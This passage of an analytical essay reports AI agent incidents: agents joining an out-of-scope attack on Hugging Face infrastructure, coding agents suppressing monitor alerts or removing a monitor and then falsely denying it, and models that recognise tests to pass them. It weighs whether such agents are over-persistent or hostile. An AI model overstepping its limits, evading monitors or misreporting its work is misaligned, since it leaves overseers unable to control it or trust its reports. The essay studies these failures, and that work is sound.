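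An agent could be one of three types. The first respects the limits of its task, the second is over-persistent and will cross those limits to get a passing score, and the third is hostile and would take any opportunity to cross them for its own aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers start out 90% sure of the first type, 9% of the second and 1% of the third, and that the chance of joining the attack is 2% for the first type and 90% for each of the others. After an agent joins, they should be 17% sure of the first type, 75% of the second and 8% of the third. The attack makes a rule-abiding agent much less likely, but the odds of over-persistence versus hostility stay at 9 to 1.

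The agents' reasoning helps separate those two. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid detection by people, as opposed to scorers and automated security checks. Some agents also held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, then dropped the plan when an agent objected. Hostile agents would have had little reason to hold back in these ways unless they expected someone to read their reasoning.

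Many agents knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. This behavior is consistent with hostility, but also with an agent that thinks only about its task, and a few wrote that reporting the problem was not their job.

Some of the conduct fits neither type well. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help other agents, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own score. Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases. Whatever the reason, a copy that makes sacrifices for other copies still has something to protect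 after its own task ends, so threatening that copy alone is less likely to deter it.

Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. This is less evidence than it seems, because about 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also influenced one another. One admitted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The high rate shows that the internal model reliably behaves this way in these conditions, but it is little evidence of what the model would do alone or with a task it could solve.

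The incident also complicates the usual worry about evaluation awareness, since the agents recognised that they were in a test and behaved worse as a result. A model whose goal is to impress its testers will behave better when it recognises a test, whereas one whose goal is a high score may cheat. Good conduct in a test that a model recognises is therefore some evidence that it isn't the second kind of model, but doesn't help testers rule out the first.

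Researchers would normally rerun the model on solvable tasks to see whether the cheating stopped, but they could not because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model and closed it to research. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of that model had joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled METR.

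METR's assignment did not cover how training had produced this conduct, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions bear most directly on the agents' underlying type. According to The Decoder, METR had asked AI companies in July to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how those motives arise in training.

### Two agents that weakened their monitors

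In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents doing ordinary programming work weakened the systems that watch for misbehaviour (Zorz 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*). In one, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to build tests from employees' comments on Slack, a messaging service, and told it not to post anything there. When the monitoring system stalled, the agent decided that the ban on posting did not cover safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording, but no human received its alerts, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

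In the second case, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra was copying part of a program from a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. It passed the job on with a looser instruction, and the resulting program had no monitor. When the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no "satisfying explanation" for it. OpenAI wants to know whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it.

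The first case fits over-persistence fairly well. The monitoring system was stuck, and silencing its alerts let the agent finish the job while following the letter of its instructions. A simple misunderstanding is less plausible because the agent had reached the right interpretation before dropping it. An agent that wanted to escape monitoring might have done the same thing, so the case makes it less likely that the agent was careful but doesn't distinguish between the other explanations.

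The false denial in the second case is more worrying. An ambiguous instruction can excuse removing the monitor, much as a disaster can excuse a default, but it doesn't excuse a wrong answer to a direct question. Even so, the agent might have lost track of what happened in the work it delegated, or it might have lied to make its work look better. If an evasive agent would give a false answer 80% of the time and a merely over-persistent one 20% of the time, an observer who saw a 5% chance that the agent was evasive would raise that estimate to 17% after the denial.

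Observers also don't know how many relevant tasks the reported incidents came from. OpenAI says it has seen several other cases of agents launching new work without monitoring, but two incidents in a thousand such tasks would mean something quite different from two in ten million. Companies investigate and publish the strange cases, while occasions when an agent left an inconvenient monitor alone are rarely reported.

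According to Zorz, OpenAI plans three kinds of test on AI agents. Lenders have never been able to run comparable tests on a government. First, OpenAI will build paired evaluations, which could compare tasks that are identical except that the obstacle is a monitor in one and ordinary software in the other. Removing both equally often would suggest that agents are over-persistent, while removing mainly monitors would suggest that they are avoiding oversight. Second, it will restart agents many times from the same point to see how often they make the same choice. Third, it will examine their internal activity as they make that choice.

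OpenAI has told an automated reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. This is sensible, but it makes later good conduct less informative. An agent that leaves the monitor on may have been willing to do so anyway, or it may have had no choice, and the same is true of a state that complies with a treaty that constrains it.

### Deciding not to release a model

Developers have to act before they know which explanation is right. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training of advanced models for two weeks to strengthen its security and its alignment training. In September it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the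 Bar'*).

Either hostility or over-persistence would be a reason to keep the model from users, so OpenAI did not have to settle which it was. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. A model that oversteps its instructions is most dangerous in that kind of work. The same evidence of deception should therefore count more against this model than against one that only answers questions, just as a lender needs more confidence in a borrower before making a larger loan.

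The decision was costly, which makes it decent evidence that OpenAI took the test results seriously. It is weaker evidence about the models OpenAI releases. Suppose a developer has 80 aligned and 20 misaligned candidate models, and half of the misaligned ones recognise every test and therefore pass. If the developer shelves every model that fails, it releases 90, of which 10, or 11%, are misaligned. Testing has nearly halved the share of misaligned models, but more tests of the same kind will not find the rest.

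If the developer retrains the ten models that failed until they pass, and half become aligned while the other half learn to recognise the tests, it will release all 100 models, 15 of them misaligned. That is worse than shelving the ten. It is the same problem as with Gemini, but with test results in place of written reasoning. To avoid it, a developer can keep some tests out of training and use them only to decide whether to release a model.

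OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra and similar models had to pass before even its own staff could use them. The company was using GPT-6 Astra internally by October, when one of the model's agents removed a monitor and denied doing it.
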